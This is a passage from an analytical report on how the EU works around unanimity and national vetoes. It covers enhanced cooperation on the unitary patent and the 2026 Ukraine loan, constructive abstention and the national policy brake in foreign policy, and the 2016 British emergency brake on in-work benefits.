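Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation. The Court dismissed the case in April 2014 because the participants had not yet adopted a tax, and Britain was objecting to features the tax might have. Britain never needed to go back to court, because the 11 participants could not agree on which trades to cover or how to share the revenue. Tax law requires unanimity, so each of them had a veto. Estonia withdrew. France and Germany proposed a narrower version in 2019, but three years later there was still no law. *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027* (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, February 2026) describes the Ukraine loan as the fifth successful use of enhanced cooperation, a count that excludes the tax.

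### The unitary patent and the meaning of "last resort"

The European Patent Office in Munich examines patents for most of Europe, but for decades inventors then had to validate each patent country by country and often pay for translations. In 2000 the Commission proposed a single patent valid throughout the Community. Governments mostly agreed on the idea but disagreed about languages, which the Council had to settle unanimously. In the summer of 2010 the Commission suggested using the Patent Office's three languages, English, French and German. Spain and Italy refused because this would favour companies that already worked in one of them.

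On 10 December 2010 the Council recorded that it could not reach unanimity in the foreseeable future. Four days later the Commission proposed enhanced cooperation, and in March 2011 the Council authorised the other 25 members to go ahead.

Spain and Italy challenged the authorisation in the Court of Justice. They argued that the Council was using enhanced cooperation to get around the unanimity rule and shut them out. They also said it was not a last resort, because the Council had given up less than six months after the Commission published its language proposal.

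The Court ruled against them on 16 April 2013, in *Spain and Italy v Council*. It found that the treaties do not reserve enhanced cooperation for subjects decided by majority, so using it when one or two states withhold their consent does not evade the unanimity rule. It also found that a treaty article referring to protection "throughout the Union" does not rule out enhanced cooperation. Böttner highlights this point because many EU powers use similar wording.

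The Court held that enhanced cooperation is a last resort, which the Council may authorise only when it cannot adopt a law for the whole EU in the foreseeable future. It makes little difference whether some states have no interest in a law or all want one but disagree about its content. The Court left the assessment largely to the Council, which it considered best placed to judge whether governments are still willing to compromise. Judges check only whether the Council examined the question carefully and impartially and gave adequate reasons. The Court found that the Council had met this standard, because the negotiations had begun in 2000 and had covered several language arrangements.

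This is a weak safeguard for an objector. Most of the ministers who decide whether talks have failed want to go ahead, and a government that keeps refusing to compromise gives them evidence of failure. The Court also accepted that participants may adopt rules the outsiders would have rejected, as long as the outsiders can still exercise their own powers and rights.

The 25 states adopted the patent regulations in December 2012, two years after the deadlock. Spain challenged those too and lost in May 2015. Italy joined that September. The first unitary patents did not appear until June 2023, mainly because the system also needed a new patent court. The states created that court through a separate international agreement, and Brexit and a case in the German Constitutional Court delayed it.

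Spain's refusal only partly protected it. A unitary patent has no effect in Spain, but a Spanish company that sells in Germany or France can infringe one there, and the text that defines the patent is in one of the three languages Spain objected to. Spain might have got slightly better terms by bargaining for longer, although ten years of talks had not produced terms that everyone accepted.

### The Ukraine loan

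The second case began with a plan to finance Ukraine from Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Belgium, which holds most of them, feared the legal and financial consequences and wanted the other members to share the risk without limit. On 18 December 2025, the European Council failed to agree on the plan. The leaders decided instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the capital markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Ukraine would repay the loan only if it received reparations from Russia.

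Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to pay for this and stayed out. On 22 December the other 24 members asked the Commission for enhanced cooperation, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries invited to approve establishment of enhanced cooperation*. The Commission proposed it the next day, Parliament consented on 21 January, and the Council authorised it on 29 January. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/467 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the 24 participants and has Article 212 as its legal basis, which covers financial cooperation with countries outside the EU.

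Article 212 requires only a qualified majority, which three states are too few to block, so the Council could have outvoted Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia and made the loan in the name of all 27. The supporters needed enhanced cooperation because the EU's budget was to guarantee the borrowing and pay the interest. That meant amending the long-term budget under Article 312, which requires unanimity, and the three consented only in return for being exempted from the costs.

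Peters and colleagues report a Commission estimate that the costs will be about €1 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year from 2028. The common budget pays, but the EU adjusts the contributions of the three non-participating members so that they do not share the expense.

Parliament approved the whole package on 11 February. On 23 February the Council adopted the loan and a second regulation that let part of the money go through an existing aid programme. Hungary and Slovakia then blocked the budget amendment, although both had earlier agreed to it. Their complaint was about the delivery of Russian oil through Ukraine, not the loan's terms. Britain had also blocked unrelated measures in 1996, in a dispute over beef.

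The Council adopted the amendment in April, and the Commission could then start paying out (EUbusiness' *EU Council finalises EUR 90 bn support loan to Ukraine*, 2026). The group's law was in place about ten weeks after the December summit, but the Commission had to wait around two months longer for states that had already left the scheme before it could pay out the money.

The loan also stretched the last-resort requirement. Wolfstädter and Kreilinger observe that neither the treaties nor the Court has specified the length of the "reasonable period", but that in earlier cases the Council and Commission sought consensus for at least a year. In December 2025, only 19 days passed between the Commission's proposal to use the Russian assets and the request by the 24. The outsiders had accepted the arrangement, so they had little reason to challenge the timing in court.

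### Does the exit discourage objectors?

A government that expects the others to go ahead without it has less to gain from blocking. Böttner describes two disputes in which the prospect of enhanced cooperation may have been enough to get all the members to agree. In September 2001 the Commission proposed the European arrest warrant, under which states would surrender suspects to one another. For a list of offences, they would no longer check whether the conduct was a crime in both countries. Italy wanted a shorter list and could have vetoed the measure. Parliament and the Commission called for going ahead without Italy, which gave in, and the Council adopted the warrant in June 2002. In the second dispute, over a directive on energy taxes, the Commission publicly raised the idea of a smaller group going ahead after four years of deadlock, and the Council agreed on the directive in 2003.

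Neither case is strong evidence. The arrest warrant proposal came eight days after the 11 September attacks, when blocking an anti-terrorism measure would have been politically difficult for any government. Böttner himself points to outside pressure and Italy's reputation at home. The energy directive took almost two years after the threat, so ordinary bargaining could explain it equally well.

The threat has also failed. The Commission proposed a directive against discrimination in 2008. The Italian presidency suggested enhanced cooperation in 2014, but the Council rejected it, partly because it wanted consistent protection of basic rights, so the directive's opponents had no reason to fear being left behind. In 2005 a plan to link car taxes to carbon emissions also needed unanimity. A member of the European Parliament proposed that the willing states adopt it alone, but those states dropped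 it. Böttner thinks they probably did not want to carry a burden that others refused.

These failures suggest that the threat works only if the supporters would be better off going ahead alone. Courts in Germany and Spain can apply the same divorce rules whatever Swedish courts do, and a patent that covers most of the EU is worth having without Spain. A transaction tax is different because traders can move their business to a country without one.

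Six uses of enhanced cooperation in 16 years have not divided the EU very deeply, and several outsiders later joined. Critics still worry that the procedure splits the EU into clubs, and by 2017, according to Wolfstädter and Kreilinger, only eight states belonged to all five schemes that the Council had authorised. A more serious objection is that the procedure suits only subjects that hardly affect the states outside. The successes in family law fit this, but the patent fits less well because it plainly affects Spanish companies.

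The outsiders' effect on the group seems to matter more than the group's effect on them. They can attract business away from it, as with the tax, or enjoy the benefits without contributing. Wolfstädter and Kreilinger discuss a 2015 suggestion to relocate refugees through enhanced cooperation. The governments that refused to take refugees would have been happy to stay out, leaving the participants with all the work. An outsider may also hold a veto over another decision the group needs, as Hungary and Slovakia did in February 2026.

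The participants now doubt whether others should be allowed to stay out of paying for Ukraine. On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed another loan of up to €45 billion, and Bulgaria said it would join the original three in staying out (EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan*, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already written to the European Council's president, António Costa, that every member must promise a fair contribution "without exception" before the leaders discussed other questions with financial consequences (B.T.'s *Tyskland truer med nej til EU-budget*, 2026). His demand put the EU's next long-term budget at risk, since Germany has a veto over it too.

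On 26 November Bulgaria agreed to take part but not to pay for weapons, according to Euronews' *After initial reluctance, Bulgaria will join €45 billion Ukraine loan* (2026). That brought the number of supporters back to 24. Germany's pressure may have persuaded Bulgaria, but the other three had still not agreed when the budget talks broke down the next day, leaving the loan unresolved. The leaders were due to try again on 17 and 18 December (ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall*, 2026).

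## Constructive abstention and the national policy brake in foreign affairs

Supporters of a blocked foreign policy decision can rarely turn to enhanced cooperation, because any government can block its authorisation. Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* makes unanimity the normal rule in this field, which covers sanctions, missions abroad and joint positions on events in other countries.

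The same article contains two softer devices, constructive abstention and the national policy brake, which both date from the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam.

### How constructive abstention works

A minister who abstains can add a formal declaration that frees the country from applying the decision. The country must still refrain from any action likely to conflict with or impede the decision, and the other members must respect its position. Under Article 41 of the same treaty, the declaration also frees the country from paying for a military operation.

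A state that abstains without a declaration still has to apply the decision.

Under the treaty, a decision fails if the states making such declarations make up at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, that means at least nine states with a combined population of at least about 150.7 million on the 2026 figures. Germany and France together have slightly more than a third of the population, so they could defeat a decision by abstaining with any seven others. The 13 smallest members could block a qualified majority vote, but they could not defeat a decision by abstaining, even if they all did so.

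The Jacques Delors Institute reads this limit as a kind of "super-qualified majority" that should guide future foreign policy decisions. The idea is attractive because the EU could then act whenever the objectors fell short of the limit. But it works only if every objector agrees to abstain, because a single vote against still defeats the decision.

The EU normally needs two measures to impose economic sanctions: a foreign policy decision, which requires unanimity, and a regulation, which requires only a qualified majority. A government that made a declaration on the decision would probably still be bound by the regulation. In October 2022 Belgium abstained on the eighth package of sanctions against Russia, according to reports in the newspaper L'Echo cited by Bartoloni (2022). A declaration would probably not have exempted Belgian companies from the sanctions.

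### From Kosovo to Ukraine

Cyprus made the first known use of constructive abstention in February 2008, when the EU set up a mission of police, judges and customs officers in Kosovo. Kosovo was about to declare independence from Serbia, and Cyprus opposed that independence. Cyprus did not want to approve the mission but was willing to let it go ahead. A study by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) cites the case as an example of how constructive abstention can work.

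The next well-known cases came 14 years later. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council agreed to pay for lethal weapons for the Ukrainian army through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU's budget. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, abstained constructively and put their share of the money towards non-lethal supplies. In October 2022 Hungary abstained constructively when the Council set up a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers.

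In each of these cases, the abstaining government was willing to let the EU act as long as it did not have to take part. This makes constructive abstention useful to a country with a legal or political commitment to neutrality. A paper from the University of Malta discusses it as an option for Malta, which has had a neutrality clause since 1987. Constructive abstention is of little use to a government that wants to block the decision. Hungary abstained on the training mission but vetoed or delayed many other measures on Russia and Ukraine.

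Some governments hoped that the cases of 2022 would start a habit. In an article published by the German Federal Foreign Office, supporters of majority voting described an "emerging trend" and promised to review their positions systematically for chances to abstain constructively instead of voting against. That promise is easy to keep when a government's objection is weak, but harder on the subjects it cares about most, as Germany has since shown over Israel.

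### The national policy brake, step by step

Article 31 allows the Council to decide by qualified majority in four cases:

- when it acts on a European Council decision about the EU's strategic interests and objectives;
- when the High Representative makes a proposal that the European Council has specifically requested;
- when it implements an action or position that it has already adopted;
- when it appoints a special representative, such as an envoy to a conflict region.

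In the first three cases, the governments have normally already agreed on the general policy, so they vote on how to carry it out. None of the four cases covers decisions with military or defence implications.

A minister who expects to lose one of these votes can cite "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and the Council then cannot vote. If the High Representative finds no solution that the country can accept, the Council may decide by qualified majority to refer the matter to the European Council, which must decide unanimously. The objecting country's leader can block the decision there by voting against it, or abstain and let it pass.

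This procedure protects the objector more than the emergency brakes on criminal law and social security. Those brakes have a four-month limit, and nine states can then go ahead alone on criminal law. Article 31 sets no deadline for the High Representative's search for a solution and does not oblige the Council to refer the matter to the leaders, so the proposal stays blocked if the ministers do nothing.

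Suppose the Council has unanimously set up a civilian mission, and most ministers now want to change its operating rules. They could do this by qualified majority, but one government invokes the brake. The mission continues under the old rules until that government accepts a compromise or the leaders agree unanimously. The government cannot use the brake to end the mission, because it has already approved it.

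The word "stated" means the objector must give its reasons. The treaty does not specify who judges whether they are vital, and the Court of Justice has only limited jurisdiction over foreign policy. A government with a weak excuse would therefore be more likely to irritate its partners than to lose in court.

### From Amsterdam to the present text

Muñoz's *Voting in the Council of the European Union* traces the brake to the Luxembourg compromise of 1966. She writes that the Treaty of Amsterdam was the first to include provisions in the spirit of that compromise. France had failed to get a written right of veto from its partners in 1966, but 31 years later all the member states accepted one for foreign policy, where they were introducing limited majority voting.

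The Amsterdam version required "important" reasons, which the Lisbon Treaty changed to "vital" ones. Lisbon also added mediation by the High Representative. Before that, the Council could refer a dispute to the European Council as soon as a state objected.

The Treaty of Amsterdam gave states a similar safeguard against enhanced cooperation in other fields, so that one government could stop a smaller group of states from going ahead. The current treaties no longer include it. If they did, Spain and Italy might have been able to stop the unitary patent in 2011.

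No formal use of the brake in foreign policy appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence about its strength, because ministers have had few occasions to use it. The article published by the German Foreign Office proposed putting majority voting "to a practical test" in areas where the treaty already allowed it, which suggests that the Council seldom voted even there. A minister can also object informally before anyone proposes a vote, as governments often did instead of formally invoking the Luxembourg compromise.

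The brake would matter more if majority voting spread. Under Article 31(3), the passerelle clause, the heads of government can extend majority voting to further subjects without amending the treaty, but only unanimously. According to a 2025 analysis on the legal website Verfassungsblog, a state can cite vital reasons of national policy to block the move away from unanimity, which would effectively restore its veto.

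The lawyers Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno are more optimistic in *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They think the leaders could extend majority voting to all foreign policy except military and defence matters, although the clause refers only to other "cases". They accept that the brake would probably still apply. For example, they expect that Israel's security would meet the test for Germany, which regards it as part of its *Staatsräson*, or reason of state.

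A change that left every state with a brake would still make obstruction somewhat harder, though Goldmann and Alemanno concede that it could have limited practical significance. Instead of voting no without an explanation, a government would have to state a vital reason, defend it to the High Representative and perhaps repeat it in front of the other leaders. That might deter a government from holding up sanctions to win an unrelated concession, but it would not stop one with a serious objection.

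The table compares the choices open to a single government.

| Choice | Can the EU act? | Must the state apply the decision? | Must it explain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abstention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constructive abstention | Yes, unless the abstainers reach a third of both states and population | No, but it must not obstruct | It must make a formal declaration |
| National policy brake | Only if the state accepts a solution or no leader votes against | Yes, if the EU adopts the decision | Yes, with "vital" reasons |
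| Vote against, under unanimity | No | There is no decision to apply | No |

### Who vetoes, and how often

Governments use outright vetoes far more often than constructive abstention or the national policy brake. Michal Ovádek has counted 48 vetoes of foreign policy measures, budget decisions and steps towards enlargement. Hungary cast 21 of them (44%) and Poland seven (Euronews, 2026). Greece, the Netherlands and Austria cast two each, and Cyprus, Romania and Bulgaria were among the states that cast at least one. The count starts in 2011 and was reported in late March 2026 (Africanews, 2026), so it covers nearly all of Viktor Orbán's 16 years as Hungarian prime minister. He lost an election in April 2026.

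A report for the European Parliament that covered only foreign policy found at least 30 vetoes between 2016 and 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thinks the true number is probably much higher. Hungary was responsible for 60% of the 30, or about 18, according to the television channel ATV, cited in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary's EU vetoes*.

These counts are hard to reconcile. If Hungary had cast 18 foreign policy vetoes by 2022, Ovádek's total of 21 would leave only three for everything else, including its vetoes on budgets and enlargement and all its obstruction over Russia and Ukraine from 2023 onwards. The two counts probably use different definitions of a veto. Researchers have to decide whether to include cases where a government blocks a text once and accepts it a week later, or only signals that it will object. Both counts still show Hungary far ahead of any other member.

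Many vetoes delayed decisions but did not defeat them. In September 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions on Belarus because it wanted sanctions on Turkey as well. The EU eventually adopted the Belarus sanctions, and the European Parliamentary Research Service concludes that unanimity slowed the decision without stopping it. Hungary also repeatedly delayed sanctions against Russia, but usually voted for them in the end. Delay was often enough for Orbán's purposes, because he could trade his consent for concessions. Goldmann and Alemanno regard the release of Hungary's frozen EU funds as the most notable concession he won.

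The possibility of a veto also affects decisions that never reach a vote, so a count of vetoes leaves out the statements that officials weakened or dropped because they expected one. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that foreign ministers now issue joint conclusions less often, and that the texts they do issue are weak compromises. It also lists countries on which the EU has agreed human rights sanctions or similar measures despite the unanimity rule, including Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Venezuela.

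National vetoes continued after Hungary's change of government. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reports that Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, also kept Ukraine from advancing towards membership. In late August 2026 Slovenia blocked a joint statement criticising Israeli settlement plans in the West Bank. Goldmann and Alemanno add that Slovakia has partly taken over Hungary's role on Russia, and that Germany has blocked sanctions against Israeli politicians and restrictions on trade with the settlements. The German and Slovenian cases are awkward for the reformers because both countries had joined a group of states that wants more majority voting.

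### Ways around the veto

The other governments have found some ways to act without the objector's consent. From March 2025 the president of the European Council issued statements on Ukraine that 26 leaders endorsed, all except Hungary's. Goldmann and Alemanno say it is unclear whether Hungary formally abstained or the president went ahead anyway. This approach works for a political statement, but sanctions need a firmer legal basis.

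A more powerful method is to base a measure on a treaty article outside foreign policy. The EU is phasing out Russian fossil fuels under its trade powers, which require only a qualified majority. In December 2025 it used an article on economic policy to keep Russian central bank assets frozen. In the summer of 2026 some members tried to restrict trade with Israeli settlements in the same way.

The Court of Justice limits this method by using a measure's content and aims to determine its "centre of gravity". Trade powers can cover a measure that is essentially meant to regulate trade and has direct and immediate effects on it. Goldmann and Alemanno argue that this includes a ban on settlement goods, since trade policy has to respect international law. They also suggest that sanctions on named individuals might qualify, but that seems much more doubtful, because freezing one politician's bank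 account has little to do with regulating trade. If the Court accepted such a broad reading, the unanimity rule in Article 31 would protect very little.

### The eleven-state letter of September 2026

Germany has led the campaign to reform the rules from within. In May 2023 several governments formed a "Group of Friends" to explore the majority voting that the treaties already allow. By July 2025 it had 12 members, according to the Council of the European Union's *QMV in CFSP* (2025), and some had sent the EU's diplomatic service an options paper that included a "safety net" for vital national interests. An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles suggests testing such safety nets on cybersecurity, which directly affects national security but also requires cooperation.

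On 1 September 2026, *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (Euronews, 2026) revealed a letter to Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, signed by Germany, France, Spain, Romania, Austria, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and the EU's three Nordic members (Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Austria was new to the campaign, while Italy and Slovenia, both members of the Group of Friends, did not sign. The 11 signatories have more than 60% of the EU's population, but they are four short of the 15 states needed for a qualified majority, and changing the voting rule requires unanimity.

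The letter proposes five principles, which Armenpress' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* lists. Governments should:

- uphold sincere cooperation and mutual solidarity;
- replace vetoes with constructive abstentions more often;
- stop linking foreign policy decisions to substantially unrelated matters;
- explore ways to move from unanimity to qualified majority voting within the present treaties;
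- give "substantiated vital reasons" when they block such a move.

Euractiv, which saw a draft, reports that the signatories accept a state's right to stop a majority vote for vital reasons of national policy but want it to justify its objection clearly. They also ask governments to raise concerns early enough to leave time for a compromise. In 1985, Geoffrey Howe wanted something similar for the Luxembourg compromise.

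The letter creates no new obligations. Its signatories say that the legal framework for all five principles already exists, so a government that ignored them would face no penalty beyond the existing rules. The principle against linking unrelated matters is in theory the most useful, because it covers what Hungary did when it held up the Ukraine loan over an oil pipeline. But a government can usually get around it by inventing an objection to the proposal itself. The principle would work best against a government that cared about its reputation, and Orbán showed little sign of caring about his.

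### What smaller states fear

*11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that smaller members have traditionally seen unanimity as protection against the largest ones dictating decisions. None of the Baltic states signed the letter. Size is only part of the explanation, though, because Luxembourg, one of the smallest members, signed, as did Denmark and Finland.

Two opinion articles object to replacing vetoes with constructive abstention. The Conservative's *Ireland's Ambivalence on EU Council Unanimity* accepts that abstention can be useful in exceptional circumstances, and that Ireland has used it over military support for Ukraine, but says it cannot replace unanimity. The article also warns Ireland not to promote majority voting during its Council presidency in the second half of 2026. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the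 desert* argues that abstaining is no substitute for a government's right to refuse a common position.

If the EU adopts a hostile position towards a small member's powerful neighbour, the neighbour may retaliate against that member whether or not it abstained. Constructive abstention would free the small state from applying the decision, but it would not protect it from retaliation. The national policy brake would offer more protection, though only for decisions taken by qualified majority.

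Goldmann and Alemanno reply that unanimity mainly helps large states. A large member can insist on protecting its special interests abroad, while a small one is pressed to give way and must choose carefully when to resist. They also argue that a foreign power needs to win over only one government to stop the other 26. Ovádek's figures do not clearly support the first claim, since Hungary has about 2% of the EU's population and Germany and France are not among the most frequent users of the veto. But a count of vetoes would miss a large state's influence if officials never proposed what it was sure to oppose. The second claim is stronger, as the European Parliamentary Research Service describes one veto that majority voting would have helped the EU to overcome, which would also have reduced China's influence over EU policy.

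Changing the qualified majority itself might reassure smaller members. Nuttall mentions an earlier Franco-German proposal to require 60% of states representing 60% of the population. In a union of 27, any 11 states could then block a decision instead of 13, while opponents relying on population would have to represent more than 40% of it, rather than more than 35%. This would make it easier for small states to block decisions together and harder for a few large ones to do so. The EU has not adopted the proposal.

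### What has followed

The foreign ministers discussed the letter on 2 September at an informal meeting in Ireland. Kallas described the choice as "unity versus unanimity" and wanted the EU to respond to crises more nimbly, according to Bonini (2026), in *Unity versus unanimity*. Ministers from Spain, France and Romania pressed for faster decisions. Informal meetings cannot take decisions. Spoek (2026), in *Nederland, Duitsland en Frankrijk*, reports that Kallas repeated some of the letter's points afterwards but nothing formal followed.

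Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* called any change unlikely in the short term, because a single leader can block use of the passerelle clause. No switch to majority voting appeared to have followed by early December. The signatories could still abstain more often without anyone else's permission, and Germany could begin with the measures on Israel.

### Suspending the votes of future members

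The governments have made more progress on restricting countries that have not yet joined. In October 2026 they began discussing tougher safeguards for newcomers, which the press calls "anti-Orbán" safeguards, with Montenegro first in line, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro* (2026). By November the EU was considering 15-year safeguards and limits on new members' votes, Euronews' *La UE busca vetar votos a nuevos socios y acorrala a Montenegro* (2026) reported.

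On 7 December, Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026) reported that the EU was close to agreeing a plan to let existing members suspend the voting rights of a newcomer that seriously breached the EU's rules and values. Montenegro's accession treaty would set the precedent for later entrants.

The EU can suspend a member's votes under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but only after all the other heads of government agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. One ally can therefore protect the accused state. The EU opened Article 7 proceedings against Poland and Hungary, and neither lost its vote. A safeguard in an accession treaty could make it easier to suspend the new member's votes.

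The candidates will have no say in designing the safeguards, Euronews reported in November (*EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards*, 2026). They could refuse to sign an accession treaty, but a country that has spent years preparing for membership is unlikely to refuse over a power it does not expect other members to use.

The plan would leave every current member's veto in place, including those of Hungary, Slovakia and Germany. Every veto in Ovádek's count came from a present or former member. The plan would also address breaches of the EU's rules and values rather than obstruction in foreign policy. A new member that respected the courts and the press could still block sanctions repeatedly. If it lost its vote for attacking them, it could no longer use a veto even to protect a vital interest.

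## The 2016 British brake on in-work benefits

Accession treaties have limited newcomers' rights before. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the EU in 2004, existing members could restrict access to jobs for workers from those countries for up to seven years. Britain chose not to, and far more people came than its government had forecast. By late 2015, net migration to Britain from all countries exceeded 300,000 a year. David Cameron had promised a referendum on EU membership by the end of 2017, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The UK's 'new settlement' in the EU* (2016), and he wanted concessions that would let him campaign to stay.

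### What Britain asked for and what it got

Cameron set out his demands in *A New Settlement for the United Kingdom in a Reformed European Union* (10 Downing Street, 2015), a letter to Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council. He wanted people from other member states to qualify for in-work benefits or social housing only after living in Britain and contributing for four years. In-work benefits top up the income of people in low-paid jobs, and in Britain these were mainly tax credits and housing benefit. He also wanted Britain to stop paying child benefit for children living abroad.

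The four-year wait conflicted with a basic rule of EU law. Workers who move to another member state have a right to the same "social and tax advantages" as local workers, according to Full Fact (2016), a British fact-checking organisation. Under Cameron's plan, a Polish and a British worker with the same job, wage and family could have had very different incomes for four years. EU officials called the demand "very tough" to negotiate, according to BBC News' *EU migration*.

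Tusk's draft of 2 February 2016 replaced the automatic wait with a temporary restriction that a state would need permission to impose. *The EU deal*, by the British economic research institute NIESR, quotes the draft clause, which left the number of years blank and allowed two extensions. The final text, which the leaders agreed on 19 February, set a single period of seven years and dropped the extensions.

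States could reduce child benefit to match conditions where the child lived, but could not stop paying it. The settlement did not give Britain its four-year wait for social housing. The government instead planned a longer local residence requirement for everyone, including British citizens.

### How the safeguard would have worked

The British government called the device an "emergency brake", while the settlement (European Council, 2016) calls it an "alert and safeguard mechanism". The mechanism could exist only once the Commission had proposed an amendment to the EU regulation on the free movement of workers and the Council and the Parliament had adopted it. The member states' governments promised to do all they could to adopt the amendment quickly. As the legal scholar Steve Peers (2016) points out in *Renegotiation by the United Kingdom of its constitutional relationship*, the Parliament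 was not a party to the settlement and had made no such promise.

Once the amendment was in force, a state would have had to go through three steps:

1. The state notifies the Commission and the Council that exceptional numbers of workers have been arriving from other member states over a long period. It must also claim one of three effects: on essential aspects of its social security system, on its labour market, where the difficulties must be serious and likely to last, or on its public services, which must be under excessive pressure.
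2. The Commission examines the claim and the reasons for it, and proposes an authorisation to the Council.
3. The Council authorises the state to restrict in-work benefits "to the extent necessary".

Any member state could have applied to use the brake, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2016), although Britain might have been the only one to do so.

The settlement did not specify how the Council would vote. Peers assumes a qualified majority, the treaties' default, so no single government could have vetoed the request. At least 16 of the 28 member states would have had to vote in favour. Most of the workers affected would have come from the 13 countries that had joined since 2004, which could have blocked the request on their own, but only if all of them voted against it.

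The Lisbon Treaty's brake on social security law lets one minister suspend a draft, and the draft fails if EU leaders do nothing. Under the 2016 safeguard, by contrast, Britain could have asked to restrict benefits for newly arrived workers, but inaction would have left those benefits in place. The restriction needed a proposal from the Commission and approval by the Council, including most of the other governments.

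### What a worker would have lost

The safeguard covered only newly arriving workers and only non-contributory benefits, which do not depend on social insurance payments. The Council could authorise restrictions on each worker's access to these benefits for up to four years from the start of employment. The restrictions had to begin with complete exclusion and then ease gradually, but the text did not specify the steps.

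Suppose a couple with one child arrives from Poland in January 2018, when the safeguard is already in use. One parent immediately starts working 35 hours a week at £6.70 an hour, the minimum wage in 2015–16, and earns £12,194 a year. The other stays at home. *EU migration, welfare benefits and EU membership*, by the Migration Observatory at the University of Oxford, puts such a family's tax credits at £5,747 a year. The table assumes that access rises by a quarter each year and that wages and benefit rates stay the same.

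| Year of work | Share of benefit allowed | Tax credits received | Tax credits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | £0 | £5,747 |
| Second | 25% | £1,437 | £4,310 |
| Third | 50% | £2,874 | £2,873 |
| Fourth | 75% | £4,310 | £1,437 |
| Fifth | 100% | £5,747 | £0 |

The family would lose about £14,400 over four years. In the first year, its combined income from wages and tax credits would be 32% lower than without the safeguard. A single person without children in the same job would qualify for only £407 a year and lose about £1,000 in total. A childless couple who both worked 35 hours at the minimum wage would lose nothing, because they would not qualify for tax credits.

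The seven-year limit is harder to interpret. The text applied the authorisation to workers "newly arriving during a period of 7 years". If that period had begun in January 2018, someone who arrived and started work in December 2024 might have faced restrictions until December 2028, almost 11 years after the safeguard began. Peers, however, thinks the state would have had to phase out all restrictions within the seven years.

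He also lists questions the legislation would have had to settle. The text did not specify whether a Polish worker who went home for a year and returned would count as newly arriving, whether the four years kept running while someone was out of work, or how soon a state could apply again after its seven years ended.

### Approval in advance

The Commission attached a declaration that Britain already qualified and would be justified in using the mechanism "in the full expectation of obtaining approval". Its main reason was that Britain had not made full use of the temporary restrictions that recent accession treaties allowed.

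That reason does not appear in the draft declaration that NIESR quotes. The final description of the safeguard also added a reference to inflows caused by "past policies following previous EU enlargements". Both additions closely matched Britain's situation and probably made it harder for states that had restricted workers after 2004 to claim the same treatment.

The declaration did not bind the other governments. NIESR noted that the Council might accept a four-year limit but insist that workers regain some benefits much earlier. Peers found nothing in the deal suggesting that the other governments agreed with the Commission's assessment. Still, those governments had just signed a settlement designed to keep Britain in the EU, and rejecting Britain's first request would have been difficult. They were more likely to bargain over the steps by which workers would regain benefits than to refuse.

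The evidence for Britain's case was mixed. The British think tank IPPR noted in *Many unanswered questions on emergency brake* (2016) that unemployment was at a ten-year low despite high EU migration, and found little evidence that the migrants were a heavy burden on the welfare system. But it accepted that the high number of arrivals might itself justify using the brake.

### Doubts about discrimination

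Peers thought the safeguard as worded would discriminate directly, by treating people differently because of their nationality, which would make it hard to defend in the Court of Justice. Under EU law, governments can rarely justify direct discrimination. They can defend indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but mainly affects foreigners, if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

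He suggested redrafting it to cover British citizens returning from abroad as well. The Court had recently accepted the protection of public finances as a justification for indirect discrimination, in a case about Britain's refusal to pay child benefit and child tax credit to people with no right of residence. That ruling mainly concerned people who were not working, but Peers argued that its wording could also allow restrictions on workers. Britain could also have cited the four-year limit and the gradual return of benefits as evidence of proportionality. The redraft would have been politically difficult, since a British nurse coming home from Australia with children might also have had to wait for full tax credits.

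The leaders declared their decision legally binding and fully compatible with the treaties. They could bind their own governments under international law, but according to a House of Commons Library paper quoted by the law firm Cooley, the decision did not bind the EU institutions. The barrister Sir Alan Dashwood was more favourable, describing the package in the magazine Counsel as substantial and binding reform. The governments were bound to support the new legislation, but they could not guarantee that the Court would uphold it.

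### Discussion without a veto for states outside the euro

The settlement also contained a variant of the Ioannina mechanism for financial legislation. In 2016 the 19 euro members had about two-thirds of the EU's population, enough to pass a law without the other nine. Britain feared they would write rules that suited the euro area and harmed London's financial industry. The euro members were already building a banking union, in which the European Central Bank supervises their banks and a common authority deals with failing ones.

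Cameron had asked for binding principles and a way to enforce them, and had said he did not want a veto. The settlement prohibited discrimination based on a country's currency and exempted states outside the euro from paying for euro area rescues. A draft Council decision would have let a single state outside the banking union oppose a majority vote on a law covered by these principles, provided it explained how the law breached them. The Council would then have had the same duty to keep negotiating as under the ordinary mechanism.

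Britain, with about 13% of the EU's population, could not have invoked the ordinary mechanism alone. The new version also allowed the Council's president to respond by asking the heads of government to discuss the issue before the ministers voted. But the text expressly ruled out anything amounting to a veto, so the majority could still pass the law.

The UK government's *The best of both worlds* (2016) presents the new device as a substantial protection, but it would not have applied to the paper's main example of the danger. The device covered only legislation on which all the ministers voted. In the example, the European Central Bank had wanted clearing houses that handled large volumes of euro trades to be located in the euro area, and Britain challenged the policy in the EU's General Court and won.

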